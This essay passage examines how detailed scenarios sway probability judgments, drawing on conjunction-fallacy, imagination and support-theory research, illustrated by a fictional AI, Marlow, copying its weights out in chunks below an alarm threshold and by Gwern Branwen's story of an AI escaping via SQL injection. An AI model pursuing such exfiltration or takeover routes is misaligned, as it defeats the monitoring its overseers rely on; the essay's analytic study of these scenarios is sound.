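If an AI system does copy itself out of a company, it almost certainly uses a computer network, so mentioning the network barely lowers the story's probability. It is very unlikely to send the last piece to Rotterdam on the eleventh day, so adding those details removes nearly all of that probability. The chance that the system copies itself out at all stays the same. Yudkowsky also makes this point when he suggests that the forecasters consider any reason the two countries might break off relations.

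People can know about the error without knowing how to correct it. A reader who commented on *Conjunction Fallacy* said he would have been "pretty helpless" at the forecasting congress, because he would have had only one estimate and no way to tell what he would have said about the other version or which estimate was further off.

Yudkowsky's argument also applies to stories with happy endings. His 2006 chapter describes a person who dismisses a danger because he expects a United Nations commission to develop the technology first, stop it from spreading and then build a shield against every attack. That reassurance holds only if all three things happen. A detailed account of how AI companies would catch an escaping model could likewise make readers feel too safe.

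Details might also affect how much people will pay for protection. In a 1993 study described in the chapter, Johnson and colleagues asked business students about to travel to Bangkok how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. Students offered cover for the flight home would pay $17.19 on average, while those offered cover for the whole trip, which included that flight, would pay $7.44. Yudkowsky suspects that people might similarly pay more for diplomacy to prevent a nanotechnological attack by China than for a defence against such attacks from anywhere.

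Loosemore (2006) objected to an earlier version of the chapter in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, posted to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He argued that the students who judged the flood alone may never have thought of earthquakes. They would have remembered ordinary floods, few of which kill a thousand people, and given a low estimate. The students who read about the earthquake may have assumed it would cause a flood and judged how likely a deadly earthquake was. On this account, both groups reasoned sensibly about different questions. Loosemore added that futurists often mean their details as a cluster of contributing trends, not as claims that must all come true.

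Yudkowsky's reply, *Re: The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (2006), defends the standard interpretation of the experiments and tells Loosemore to read the research, but it does not address the flood example. Tversky and Kahneman had already said something close to Loosemore's first point when they described the longer version as "a reminder" that an earthquake could cause a flood. There is still an error, because a person who judges the chance of a flood should consider all its causes, but the first group, which saw the bare question, may have made it. If Loosemore is right about that group, its estimate was too low, and the detail may have revealed a route that people had overlooked. (Tversky later developed support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves.) Loosemore's second point would instead make the estimate for the detailed version too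 high, because anyone who takes the link between the earthquake and the flood for granted will overestimate the chance of both happening. He offered both points as untested possibilities.

### Did people misunderstand the question?

Loosemore also raised a more common criticism, that people in these experiments answer a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask. He thought most people would take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the shorter statement. With that wording, 57% of people rated the longer statement higher, compared with 82% for the original wording on the same rating scale, so misunderstanding may explain some of the errors. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, used bets that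 discouraged this reading and still found frequent errors.

People may also take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". Hertwig and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that everyday words such as "probability" and "and" meant something different to participants than to the experimenters. Offering a bet avoids the word "probable". Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, to be rolled 20 times. They let 125 students choose a sequence that would win them $25 if it came up. The choices included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence cannot appear without the shorter one, but 65% of the students bet on the longer one, apparently because it had a higher share of green.

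The evidence from bets about Linda is less consistent. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students which statement they would bet on for a chance to win $10, 56% chose the longer one, compared with the 85% who had called it more probable. They thought that betting made some people notice when one bet would pay and the other would not. But *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (Sides, Osherson and colleagues, 2002) found that people made the error just as often when betting as when answering questions about probability.

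People also make errors when they have all the numbers. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, describe a game from a 2005 study by Fisk and Slattery in which players win by drawing blue poker chips from bags. A single player draws from a bag with two blue chips out of ten. In a two-person team, one player's bag has two blue chips out of ten and the other's has eight, and both must draw blue. The single player wins 20% of the time and the team 16%, but 29% of adults thought the team was more likely to win. In Marshall and Meins's own three studies, adults who made more errors of this kind also tended to make more errors about people like Linda.

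When the added detail is a possible cause, people may also misread the question. Someone asked how likely an invasion of Poland and a break in relations are together may instead judge how likely the break would be if the invasion happened. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with the health survey. They asked 147 students what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher, and their second figures averaged 45%. Another 55 students estimated what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, which is the question the first group might have been answering by mistake. Their estimates averaged 59%.

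Since 45% is well below 59%, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people do not simply swap one question for the other. They suggest that the chance of the effect given the cause acts as an anchor and pulls the estimate up. The averages are also consistent with some students swapping the questions and others not. Either way, the mistake is easy to make with a story. A reader may correctly judge that Marlow would probably get out if it had that password and that alarm, and then feel she has agreed that an AI will probably get out.

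Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that all this questioning has made the conjunction fallacy one of the best replicated biases. This is fair for the Linda problem. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, includes a version in which separate groups each rated one statement on a six-point scale. The feminist bank teller scored 3.38 and the bank teller 2.43, and a second round gave much the same result. But these replications did not repeat the questions about the flood or Poland, so the evidence on forecasts still comes mainly from 1982. Researchers also disagree about the cause, and *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (2018) notes that no explanation has won general acceptance after decades of work.

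### Counting cases

Two small changes to the health survey question eliminated most of the errors. When students also had to estimate the percentage of men over 55 before judging the combination, the error rate fell from 65% to 31%. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, instead of what percentage, it fell to 25%. With both changes, it fell to 11%. People who picture 100 men can see that the men over 55 who have had a heart attack are included among all the men who have had one.

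Gigerenzer proposed in 1991 that counting cases could reduce or even eliminate many errors of judgment. Hertwig and Gigerenzer later asked people how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, and the effect vanished. But each person estimated both numbers. When Kahneman and Tversky asked separate groups of students for each number in 1996, the average estimate was again higher for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers.

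Hertwig thought the error came from the ambiguity of "and". "We invited friends and colleagues" refers to everyone who is a friend or a colleague, and "bank tellers and active feminists" could be read the same way. He asked students in Munich, 30 in each group, to estimate how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit a description. The average estimate was 132 for bank tellers and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 when "who are" replaced "and". Almost a third of the students who got the ambiguous phrase asked what it meant.

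Kahneman and Hertwig then ran three experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. They compared the ambiguous phrase with Hertwig's clearer one, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". In the first experiment, students also judged how many of the women were high school teachers. They estimated that 25 of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, but that 40 were feminist bank tellers, whichever phrase was used. In the second, they judged only one category, and their estimate with the clearer phrase was 22, almost the same as the 21 for bank tellers. In the third, they had five other categories to rank, and the effect returned with both phrases. Kahneman inferred that comparing categories makes people judge by resemblance, while a single category encourages them to analyse the wording. Hertwig replied that the choice of other categories could make the effect appear or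 disappear.

A larger replication supported Kahneman on the wording. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, asked 1,032 people to judge a single category on its own, the arrangement in which earlier results had supported Hertwig. Participants estimated that about 10 in 100 were bank tellers and that 19 or 20 were feminist bank tellers, depending on the phrase. But adding a detail that fits a person does not always make the combination seem more common. People estimated that among 100 men like James, a rebellious comic from an artistic family, 18 were Republicans and about 15 were both Republicans and artists.

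Counting therefore seems to help most when people see both the longer and the shorter description. A reader who has just finished an AI story has only the longer one and must think of the shorter one herself. After the Marlow passage, she could picture 100 ways the next ten years might go and count those in which any AI system escapes. She could then count those in which an AI escapes by slowly copying itself out through access it already had, and this second count should be no larger than the first.

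These experiments asked people to count men and women, so the method is untested on possible futures. Marshall and Meins found that asking adults to think aloud reduced their errors about people, though not about poker chips, which suggests that slowing down can help with some judgments. Even a careful reader could answer 60 to the first question and 50 to the second. Those answers obey the conjunction rule, but both could be far too high.

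## Does imagining or explaining an outcome make it seem likelier?

Someone who spends ten minutes imagining an AI escape described in a story may then judge every kind of AI escape more likely, including kinds the story never mentions. This change would not break any law of probability, so testing for violations of the conjunction rule cannot detect it. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s by asking people to imagine or explain an event that has not happened, and then to say how likely it is.

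In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either that Jimmy Carter had won or that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated Carter's chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game (a match reserved for successful teams), but the effect did not appear in their predictions of the team's record.

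Unlike most persuasion research, Carroll's election experiment can separate a mistake from a reasonable response to new information, because the students learned nothing about the candidates. Asking students to imagine a particular candidate winning has no bearing on who will win, so the two groups should have given the same answer on average. Having some students explain the event as well as imagine it made no further difference. Readers of a story are similar to the students who only imagined the event, since they picture events as they read but seldom stop to work out reasons for them.

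Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, give an idea of how large the effect can be. They recruited 115 baseball fans during the 1993 season and gave them scouting reports on the seven teams in one division. Fans who gave their estimates straight away put the Montreal Expos' chance of finishing first at 46%. Fans who first had to imagine that the Expos had won and write down what might explain it put the chance at 69%.

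We should not expect a reader who initially gives an AI escape a 4% chance to jump by 23 points too, because the Expos were a strong team in an open race, and a middling probability has more room to move than a small one. Knowing more about baseball also reduced the effect somewhat. Among the fans who explained an Expos victory, those who scored higher on a baseball quiz gave the team lower chances (a correlation of −.41).

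### Events that are hard to picture

Carroll explained his results by the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. A person might estimate a town's divorce rate by thinking of divorced friends, which works fairly well unless their friends are unusual. Imagining a Carter victory makes it easier to imagine again, and people mistake that ease for a sign that he is likely to win.

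Imagining an outcome can also affect what people do. In a 1982 study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined themselves enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe than homeowners who had received information about it. But subscribers could already count on getting cable television, so imagining it may have made the homeowners want it more without making them judge anything more likely.

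If ease of imagining makes an event seem likelier, an event that people struggle to imagine should seem less likely after they try. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) tested this with an illness in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*. Imagining the illness could raise or lower its perceived likelihood, depending on how easily people could picture it.

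Sanna and colleagues found the same pattern with history in a 2002 experiment. People read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and listed ways it could have ended differently. Those asked for two found it easy and became less inclined to see the actual result as inevitable, while those asked for ten found it hard and became more inclined to see it that way. The second group had more alternatives to consider, but they seem to have taken the difficulty of finding them as a sign that there were few.

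Technical detail may therefore make an outcome seem likelier by making it easier to imagine, even if it adds no evidence. Many people who try to imagine an AI escape can only picture a robot climbing out of a window. If they conclude that escapes are unlikely, they are treating their own ignorance of computer networks as a fact about AI. A passage about half-gigabyte pieces and a shared server makes an escape easier to picture, and may raise their estimate of its likelihood. Whether the estimate rises too far depends on how much they had lowered it because an escape was hard to picture. Too much detail can have the opposite effect, because a reader who loses track of the servers and passwords may find the escape harder to imagine than before, and so less likely.

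### One hypothesis at a time

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed the experiments and proposed a different mechanism. To imagine or explain something, a person has to assume temporarily that it is true and judge how well it explains what she knows. Meanwhile, she frames the problem around that one hypothesis, weighs the evidence in its favour and looks for more. When she stops assuming it, she remains more confident in it, and the alternatives she neglected seem less likely.

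According to Koehler, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true is enough to make it seem likelier. That would account for Carroll's experiments, in which explaining an outcome added nothing to the effect of imagining it. Reading fiction is such a task, because nobody can follow the Marlow passage without supposing that Marlow is copying itself out. A reader who supposes this sees the storage server shared with a testing firm as a way out. A reader who started by supposing that AI companies are well defended might instead have noticed that two organisations could spot the missing disk space.

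In Hirt and Markman's first experiment, students read the same evidence differently depending on what they had been asked to explain. The 307 students saw the files of a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, including each one's answers to a test of willingness to take risks. Both firefighters had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the files showed no link between risk-taking and success. Students who then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters estimated the correlation between risk-taking and success at .65. Those who explained why risk-takers might make worse ones estimated it at −.17. Students who explained nothing estimated it at .32, presumably because they already thought of firefighters as brave.

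Memory is part of the explanation. In their second experiment, 548 students read about two school football teams, Norwood and Medway, before an upcoming match. Of the facts they later recalled that favoured one side, 71% favoured Medway among students who had explained a convincing Medway win, compared with 53% among those who had explained a convincing Norwood win. Some students explained both a convincing win and a narrow win for the same team. Their recall was still lopsided, but their predictions were close to those of students who had explained nothing, so biased recall was not enough to bias predictions. This fits Koehler's account better than a simple version of Carroll's, since explaining a second version of events had stopped these students from taking the first for granted.

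In nearly all of these experiments people produced their own explanations, whereas a story supplies one. Tešić and Hahn report that being given an explanation also raises confidence in whatever it explains. It may work better than inventing one. In a 2011 study by Maguire and colleagues, people who were told that someone overslept on the day of an important meeting because a power cut had stopped the alarm clock found this less surprising than people who had to think of a reason themselves. However, people can find an event less surprising without thinking it more probable, and the oversleeping had already happened.

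### Naming the ways it could happen

Tversky and Koehler brought several of these findings together in *Support Theory* (1994). If people judge descriptions rather than events, they can give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. "Death in an accident" and "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" cover the same deaths, but the second, which Tversky and Koehler call "unpacked", tends to get a higher probability.

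In the theory, each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that a person has in mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, as against an alternative A, is its share of the total:

judged P(H) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Suppose that for some reader "an AI will escape in the next ten years" has a support of 1, and "no AI will escape" has 24. She judges the chance of an escape to be 1/25, or 4%. Someone then lists the ways the first escape might happen: the AI uses access it already has (support 0.8), a thief loses control of the weights (0.4), the AI persuades an employee to help (0.4), or it gets out in some other way (0.4). These supports add up to 2, so her answer rises to 2/26, or nearly 8%, even though she has only been given a longer description of the same event.

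People's separate estimates for the parts of an event can also add up to more than their estimate for the whole event. If four groups each judged one of those routes and answered 3%, 2%, 2% and 1%, their estimates would total 8%. A fifth group, asked about a first escape by any route, might answer 4%. The two figures should match because the routes exclude one another and cover every possibility.

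Hirt and Markman's baseball fans probably made this kind of error before they explained anything. The fans who gave the Expos a 46% chance also expected the Philadelphia Phillies, the eventual division winners, to finish slightly higher on average. If they had also given the Phillies 46%, only 8% would have been left for the other five teams, four of which they expected to be reasonably competitive. Nobody asked them about the Phillies' chances, so nothing prompted them to notice the error.

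The theory predicts the opposite effect when a description spells out the alternative. A story that followed several ordinary ways for an escape attempt to fail (a full disk, an expired password, a night-shift engineer who looks into it) should make readers think an escape less likely. When there are only two options, the probabilities people give also tend to add up to 100%. A reader who gives an escape 8% will give no escape 92%, so she can't tell from the total that the wording has changed her estimate. Tversky and Koehler found that the sum of the estimates for the parts exceeds the estimate for the whole by less when people estimate frequencies, much as counting cases reduced the conjunction fallacy.

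Loosemore's objection about the floods applies here too, because the estimate for the shorter description may be the wrong one. Imagining an outcome can improve judgment when people have underestimated a danger and are given accurate facts along with the exercise. In 2021, Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues found that pairing facts with imagined consequences gave people a better sense of the pandemic's risks, as MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes. The researchers could compare people's impressions with actual infection risks, but nobody can make that comparison for an AI escape.

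### When experts imagine many futures

Companies pay consultants to write scenarios because imagining a wider range of futures is supposed to make people less overconfident. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this idea on political experts and reported the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most of the book compares two styles of thinking. "Hedgehogs" explain the world through one big theory, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and more readily admit they may be wrong. Foxes generally made better forecasts. Caplan, in *Mind Wide Open*, describes the chapter on scenarios as a fascinating exception to that rule.

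The scenario exercises led experts to assign too much probability to too many futures, as support theory would predict, and foxes inflated their estimates most. Hedgehogs can dismiss a scenario that conflicts with their theory, but foxes take it seriously, find something plausible in it and raise its probability. They then do the same for the next scenario, until the probabilities they assign to mutually exclusive futures add up to more than 100%.

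The same openness helps foxes when they have real evidence. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised experts, foxes changed their minds about 59% as much as Bayesian reasoning required, and hedgehogs only 19%. An imagined future provides no such evidence, because nothing has happened, and people who respond as though something had will be misled by their own open-mindedness. Thoughtful readers who make a point of considering views they do not share may therefore be among those most at risk from a well-made AI scenario.

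### Imagining a different outcome

If people overrate an outcome because they have stopped considering the alternatives, making them consider one should help. Hirt and Markman tested this by asking some baseball fans to explain a second result after explaining an Expos victory.

| What the fans explained | Average chance given to the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% |
| An Expos victory | 68.6% |
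| An Expos victory, then a Cardinals victory | 45.3% |
| An Expos victory, then a Cubs victory | 51.4% |
| An Expos victory, then a victory by a team of their choice | 45.1% |
| An Expos victory, then a Marlins victory | 64.5% |

Explaining a Cardinals victory removed the whole effect. The fans ranked the Cardinals about as low as before, but they ranked the Phillies higher. The Phillies were leading the division at the time, and nobody had asked these fans to explain a Phillies victory. Explaining one plausible alternative had apparently led them to consider others. Explaining a victory for the Marlins, a new team that almost everyone expected to finish last, hardly reduced the effect.

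Considering several futures made the fans more sensible and Tetlock's experts less so, but the two results may be compatible. Hirt and Markman asked only for the Expos' chances, which the fans rated lower after thinking about other teams. If the fans had also estimated every other team's chances, their answers might have added up to well over 100%, as the experts' did. A person who imagines several futures also needs to put a number on each and check the total.

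It is also unclear which alternative a reader should imagine. In the football experiment, explaining another version of the same team's victory was enough to undo the effect. But support theory suggests that thinking of a second way for an AI to escape would make an escape seem more likely. Nobody appears to have tested the two predictions against each other. The safer choice for a reader of the Marlow passage is to imagine a different outcome, such as Ilse Brandt deleting the files on the fourth day because she needs the disk space.

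That ending has to be believable. Hirt, Kardes and Markman (2004), in *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives*, repeated the experiment with basketball and 228 students. Explaining how the Los Angeles Lakers, a strong team, might win the championship lowered the students' inflated estimate of the Portland Trail Blazers' chances. Explaining how the Los Angeles Clippers, a consistently awful team, might win pushed the Portland estimate even higher than explaining a Portland win alone. A reader whose only idea for stopping Marlow is a worldwide ban on computers might likewise finish more worried than she began.

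The remedy also worked mainly for people with a low need for structure, who do not mind ambiguity and unpredictability. It hardly affected people who prefer things simple and predictable. In the first group, the effect even carried over from one topic to another. Naming two rivals to the favourite in a contest for best television comedy, rather than eight, lowered their estimate for Portland.

Other researchers have had less success. Munnich, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Does mental simulation of alternative research outcomes reduce bias in predicted results?*, had online participants explain why taking notes by hand might improve test scores. Some then explained why laptops might be better, and others explained the result of an unrelated study. None of these groups differed from a baseline group in how likely they thought handwriting was to help.

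Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, then tested whether learning a study's results, with or without an explanation, makes people more certain that the results would hold up if someone repeated the study. They described four psychology studies to 112 online workers and 166 students. Some participants learned the results, and some also got an explanation of them. In seven of the eight comparisons, they gave much the same answers as people who had been told neither. But everybody had to explain the opposite result before answering, and Munnich and colleagues suspect that this removed the bias. The findings could therefore support that remedy or cast doubt on the bias itself, and the design cannot show which. Neither study used forecasts of real events like the election and the baseball season.

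Baseball also makes the exercise easy, because the division has seven teams and everyone knows their names. Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, asked people to explain why employees at a burger chain keep stealing food, a problem with no set list of answers. People who had to give more than one explanation described the alternatives in more detail and were more willing to look for information before acting. But having several good explanations could also make them feel they needed no more information. The future of AI has no set list of answers either, so a reader who has thought of two or three endings for Marlow may feel that she has covered the possibilities when the most probable one has not occurred to her or to the author.

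## What does technical detail add to a story's credibility?

The detailed version of Marlow's escape differs from the bare one in more than technical detail. It also has a plot that builds over eleven days, a character who nearly notices the theft, and some suspense about whether she will. If readers believed the detailed version more, any of these could be the reason. To isolate the technical detail, a researcher would need a third version with the same events and the same Ilse Brandt, but without the figures and mechanisms:

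> Every night Marlow sent a little more of itself to a machine outside the company, never enough to set off the alarm. On the eleventh night it finished, and a copy started up far away. Ilse Brandt, who was on call that weekend, wondered why the disk was so full.

If readers believed the original passage more than this one, the cause would have to be details like the shared password, the half-gigabyte pieces or the 180 gigabytes a day. Such details might persuade in four ways. They might be real evidence, as when a reader learns that a model is a set of files. They might suggest that the author knows the subject and so is probably right about the parts the reader can't check. They might make the escape easier to picture. Or they might distract the reader from a gap in the reasoning, such as Marlow having no reason to leave.

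Evidence should change a reader's mind, and signs that the author is competent should change it a little. But picturing a server clearly is not evidence that an AI will escape through it, and neither is failing to notice a gap in the story.

### What readers notice

*Fictionality and perceived realism in experiencing stories* (Busselle and Bilandzic, 2008) divides perceived realism into two judgments that readers make about a story. External realism is how well the story matches the actual world, and narrative realism is how well its events, motives and rules fit together. Yoda's lightsaber in *Star Wars* fits the story even though lightsabers don't exist, whereas a handgun, though real, would look wrong in his hand.

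According to their theory, people start by assuming that a story's world works like the real one, and they add exceptions as the story supplies them. They have little reason to notice realism, but they notice when new information doesn't fit. If a police officer in 1960s East Berlin answers a mobile phone, viewers will object unless the film has explained that she works for a secret agency with technology decades ahead of its time. Experiments support part of this theory. Readers slow down when a vegetarian character eats a cheeseburger, or when a green sweater later turns out to be blue.

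If a story seems realistic as long as nobody notices a mistake, a reader who knows nothing about computer networks will find almost any account of them realistic. She has no expectations about how network alarms work, so nothing about Marlow's alarm will seem wrong to her. Each technical detail is another chance for the author to make a mistake, but only readers who know the subject will notice it.

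She can check narrative realism much more easily. She can multiply 180 by eleven, and she would notice if Ilse Brandt were on holiday in one sentence and on call in the next. She can also see that Marlow has the password because it runs the experiments. But she can't tell whether a real company would give a model that password or set its alarm at 200 gigabytes. So a careful author can write a story that passes every check she can make but is still wrong about the world.

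In *What readers bring to the processing of fictional texts*, Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997) tested whether familiarity with a setting makes readers more critical. Students read a story containing weak and unsupported assertions, set either at their own university or at another one. Only the version set at the other university significantly affected their beliefs. The researchers concluded that a familiar setting prompts people to make the effort to disbelieve.

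Few people have worked at an AI company, so nearly everybody reads about Marlow as those students read about the other university. A famous name and a San Francisco address can make such a company seem familiar. That might make readers more critical, but it would not give them the knowledge to find the mistakes.

### Trivial details and irrelevant science

Courtroom research comes closest to testing whether people take detail as a sign that somebody knows what happened. In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, Bell and Loftus (1988) had people read about a civil case in which a car hit a pedestrian, and varied how detailed each side's conflicting eyewitness account was. The relative amount of detail affected how credible people found the witnesses and what percentage of the negligence they assigned to each party.

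Trusting the more detailed witness makes some sense, since somebody who saw an accident can usually describe it, but trivial details may be a poor guide to accuracy. Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe, in which people who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately than others did. It also cites four studies by Bell and Jones (1994) in which minor details had no significant effect on how honest a witness seemed. These results need not conflict with the earlier ones, because people can think a witness is honest and still doubt her memory.

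Technical detail in fiction cannot show that the author remembers events well, because she never witnessed them. At most it shows that she knows the subject, and it is weak evidence even of that when anybody can look up a detail such as a model's size. Knowing a model's size also doesn't tell her how likely the model is to escape.

Other experiments have tested the effect of scientific detail that is accurate but irrelevant. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and circular explanations of psychological findings. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about the "curse of knowledge", which means that people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble imagining another person's point of view.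 The circular one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only repeats the finding.

Weisberg's team then added a sentence about brain scans and the frontal lobe to some of the explanations. The sentence did not explain why the mistake happens. The 81 people without training in neuroscience and the 22 students on a neuroscience course rated circular explanations as more satisfying with the sentence than without it. The 48 experts did not, and they rated good explanations as less satisfying with it.

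Later studies mostly confirm the effect but suggest that it is small. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople. They also cite several studies, including *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, that ruled out the added length as the reason. However, *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* describes research in which people did prefer explanations that were longer, listed more causes or gave the phenomenon an empty label.

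Väth and colleagues ran two studies. In the first, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Explanation | Without the brain sentence | With the brain sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Circular | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The irrelevant sentence lowered ratings of the good explanation far more than it raised ratings of the circular one. The students were in their second or third year of a science degree, which may have made them harder to impress, and they saw only one of Weisberg's 18 topics. The pattern also varied a lot from year to year and became stable only after about 400 ratings.

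The second study covered all 18 topics, and 430 people took part online. As Weisberg had found, the irrelevant sentence raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. But Väth and colleagues found no clear evidence that it helped circular explanations more than good ones. If technical detail mainly hides gaps in the reasoning, it should help bad explanations most, which fits Weisberg's results better. The online results fit better with the idea that technical detail mainly makes the author seem competent, which should help good and bad explanations alike.

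People were also not very good at spotting circular explanations. On a scale from −3 to 3, the online participants rated good explanations 0.89 on average and circular ones 0.20. People who barely object to a circular explanation may accept it even without jargon to distract them from the flaw.

Researchers once thought that pictures of brains were especially persuasive too. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, find little support for this and point out that images may persuade people because of the information they convey. This does not contradict Carroll's finding that imagining an election result makes it seem more likely, because a brain scan is not a picture of an event.

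A reader's existing opinions may matter more than technical detail. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) reports two experiments in which people read a newspaper article about an invented brain study. They thought the study sound when its result agreed with what they already believed, and criticised the same study when it did not. Similarly, a worried reader might take Marlow's file sizes as proof that the author has done her research, while a sceptical one might think they are there only to impress.

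None of these studies asked people to estimate the probability of a future event. The closest measure, Bell and Loftus's percentage of negligence, concerned an accident that had already happened. Finding an explanation satisfying is also different from believing it, although the two probably go together.

### Good facts and weak facts

A story's technical details may include good evidence, but that evidence can be less persuasive in a story than on its own. In three experiments, Krause and Rucker's *Strategic Storytelling* (2020) compared facts presented alone with the same facts in a story. One experiment described an invented phone that could survive a fall of either 30 feet, a strong fact, or 3 feet, a weak one. Putting the facts in a story made the weak one more persuasive and the strong one less so. The likely reason is that absorbed readers check arguments less.

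An author with strong evidence that AI systems can escape might therefore do better to write an article, while one who depends on a convenient alarm has more to gain from a thriller. But phone shoppers know that surviving a 30-foot fall is impressive, whereas many readers could not tell whether a 200-gigabyte alarm is a strong or weak fact, even if they saw it on its own.

How an author arranges the facts may also matter. In four main experiments with advertisements, Krause-Galoni and Rucker (*Fact versus Fiction*) found that people thought harder about a product's merits when the story presented them together instead of scattering them. People were equally absorbed in the story either way. So a novelist with a good technical case could have a character explain it in one scene. Most thrillers instead scatter details through the action, which gives readers little chance to weigh them.

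### An escape in Gwern Branwen's story

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a short story by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, has more technical detail than almost any other AI story. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts an overnight experiment, which by the next day has produced an AI that thinks it may be Clippy, an evil AI it has read about on an old website. It escapes, takes over about a billion devices and, within a month, launches the world's remaining nuclear missiles. Branwen describes the story as grounded in the machine learning research of its time, and an annotated version links to the papers.

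The escape takes up only a few paragraphs. MoogleBook has given the AI, which it calls HQU, live Internet access, because an agent that learns from old copies of websites would be little use. HQU finds a badly written web form and breaks in with an SQL injection, entering database commands where the form expects ordinary text. It then copies its 50 terabytes of weights to the computer behind the website. No alarms go off at MoogleBook, the computer's owner doesn't notice, and the researcher is still asleep.

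The details in this scene and the pages before it are results that were established in 2022, extrapolations from them, or inventions.

| Detail | Status in 2022 | Does the escape depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection can let an attacker into a badly written website | Established | No, another way in would do |
| A neural network can "grok" a task, meaning that it suddenly masters it after long training | Established | No, another sudden gain in ability would do |
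| A model can program as well as the top 1% of people | Extrapolation | Yes, or at least on skill at hacking |
| A model that reads about an evil AI may start to act like one | Extrapolation | Yes, unless it has another motive |
| The company's alarms miss a transfer of 50 terabytes | Invention | Yes |
| An international agreement requires companies to report training runs above 50,000 petaflop-days | Invention | No |

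The two established details support points that most readers would have granted anyway, since everybody knows that hackers break into websites. The escape depends more on the extrapolations and on the silent alarms. Branwen jokes that the alarms stay silent because MoogleBook's researchers "have forgotten how to count that low". The joke has a serious point, since a company that moves huge amounts of data every day might overlook 50 terabytes. But Marlow, at its cautious 180 gigabytes a day, would need about nine months to send that much. HQU would have to send about 14 gigabits every second to finish in eight hours. Some cloud servers can receive data that fast, but few readers would think to calculate the speed, and fewer would know whether it was realistic.

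Branwen also has to explain why this experiment succeeds when most of the researcher's others fail. He offers five possible technical causes, each beginning with "perhaps". One is a single added line of code, and another is a faulty processor that gives HQU more computing power than it should have. Any one of the five would be enough, so the alternatives make the leap more probable, whereas extra steps in a plot make the whole story less probable. The size of the increase depends on how likely each cause is, which Branwen does not estimate. A sceptic could still say that the list hides the gap, because none of the five shows that such a leap is likely.

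The established results also have a use that the table doesn't show. In his introduction, Branwen invites readers to imagine a sudden AI takeover "using solely known sorts of NN [neural network] & scaling effects". A reader who thought such a takeover would require a great scientific discovery could learn from the linked papers that many of the ingredients already existed. That is real evidence, but it shows only that a takeover by this route may be possible.

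### Who follows the links?

When Branwen posted *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI researchers write, readers disagreed about what the story's links proved. One found the number of links overwhelming and said that every one led to a clear example of how the events could happen. Another called them a Gish gallop, the debating tactic of making more claims than an opponent has time to answer. A third replied that a single argument with a source for each step is nothing like a Gish gallop.

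The commenter Rob Bensinger suggested that a useful criticism would be to click on the first three links and report whether they support the story. Checking even one link can be hard work. Branwen had cited MuZero, a program that plays board games and video games, when he described a network that learns to look ahead without a separate search procedure. A reader objected that MuZero's programmers had built the search in. Another answered that MuZero's network learns to predict what the search will find, and so might learn to do some searching itself. A layperson would have to follow this argument to judge one clause of the story.

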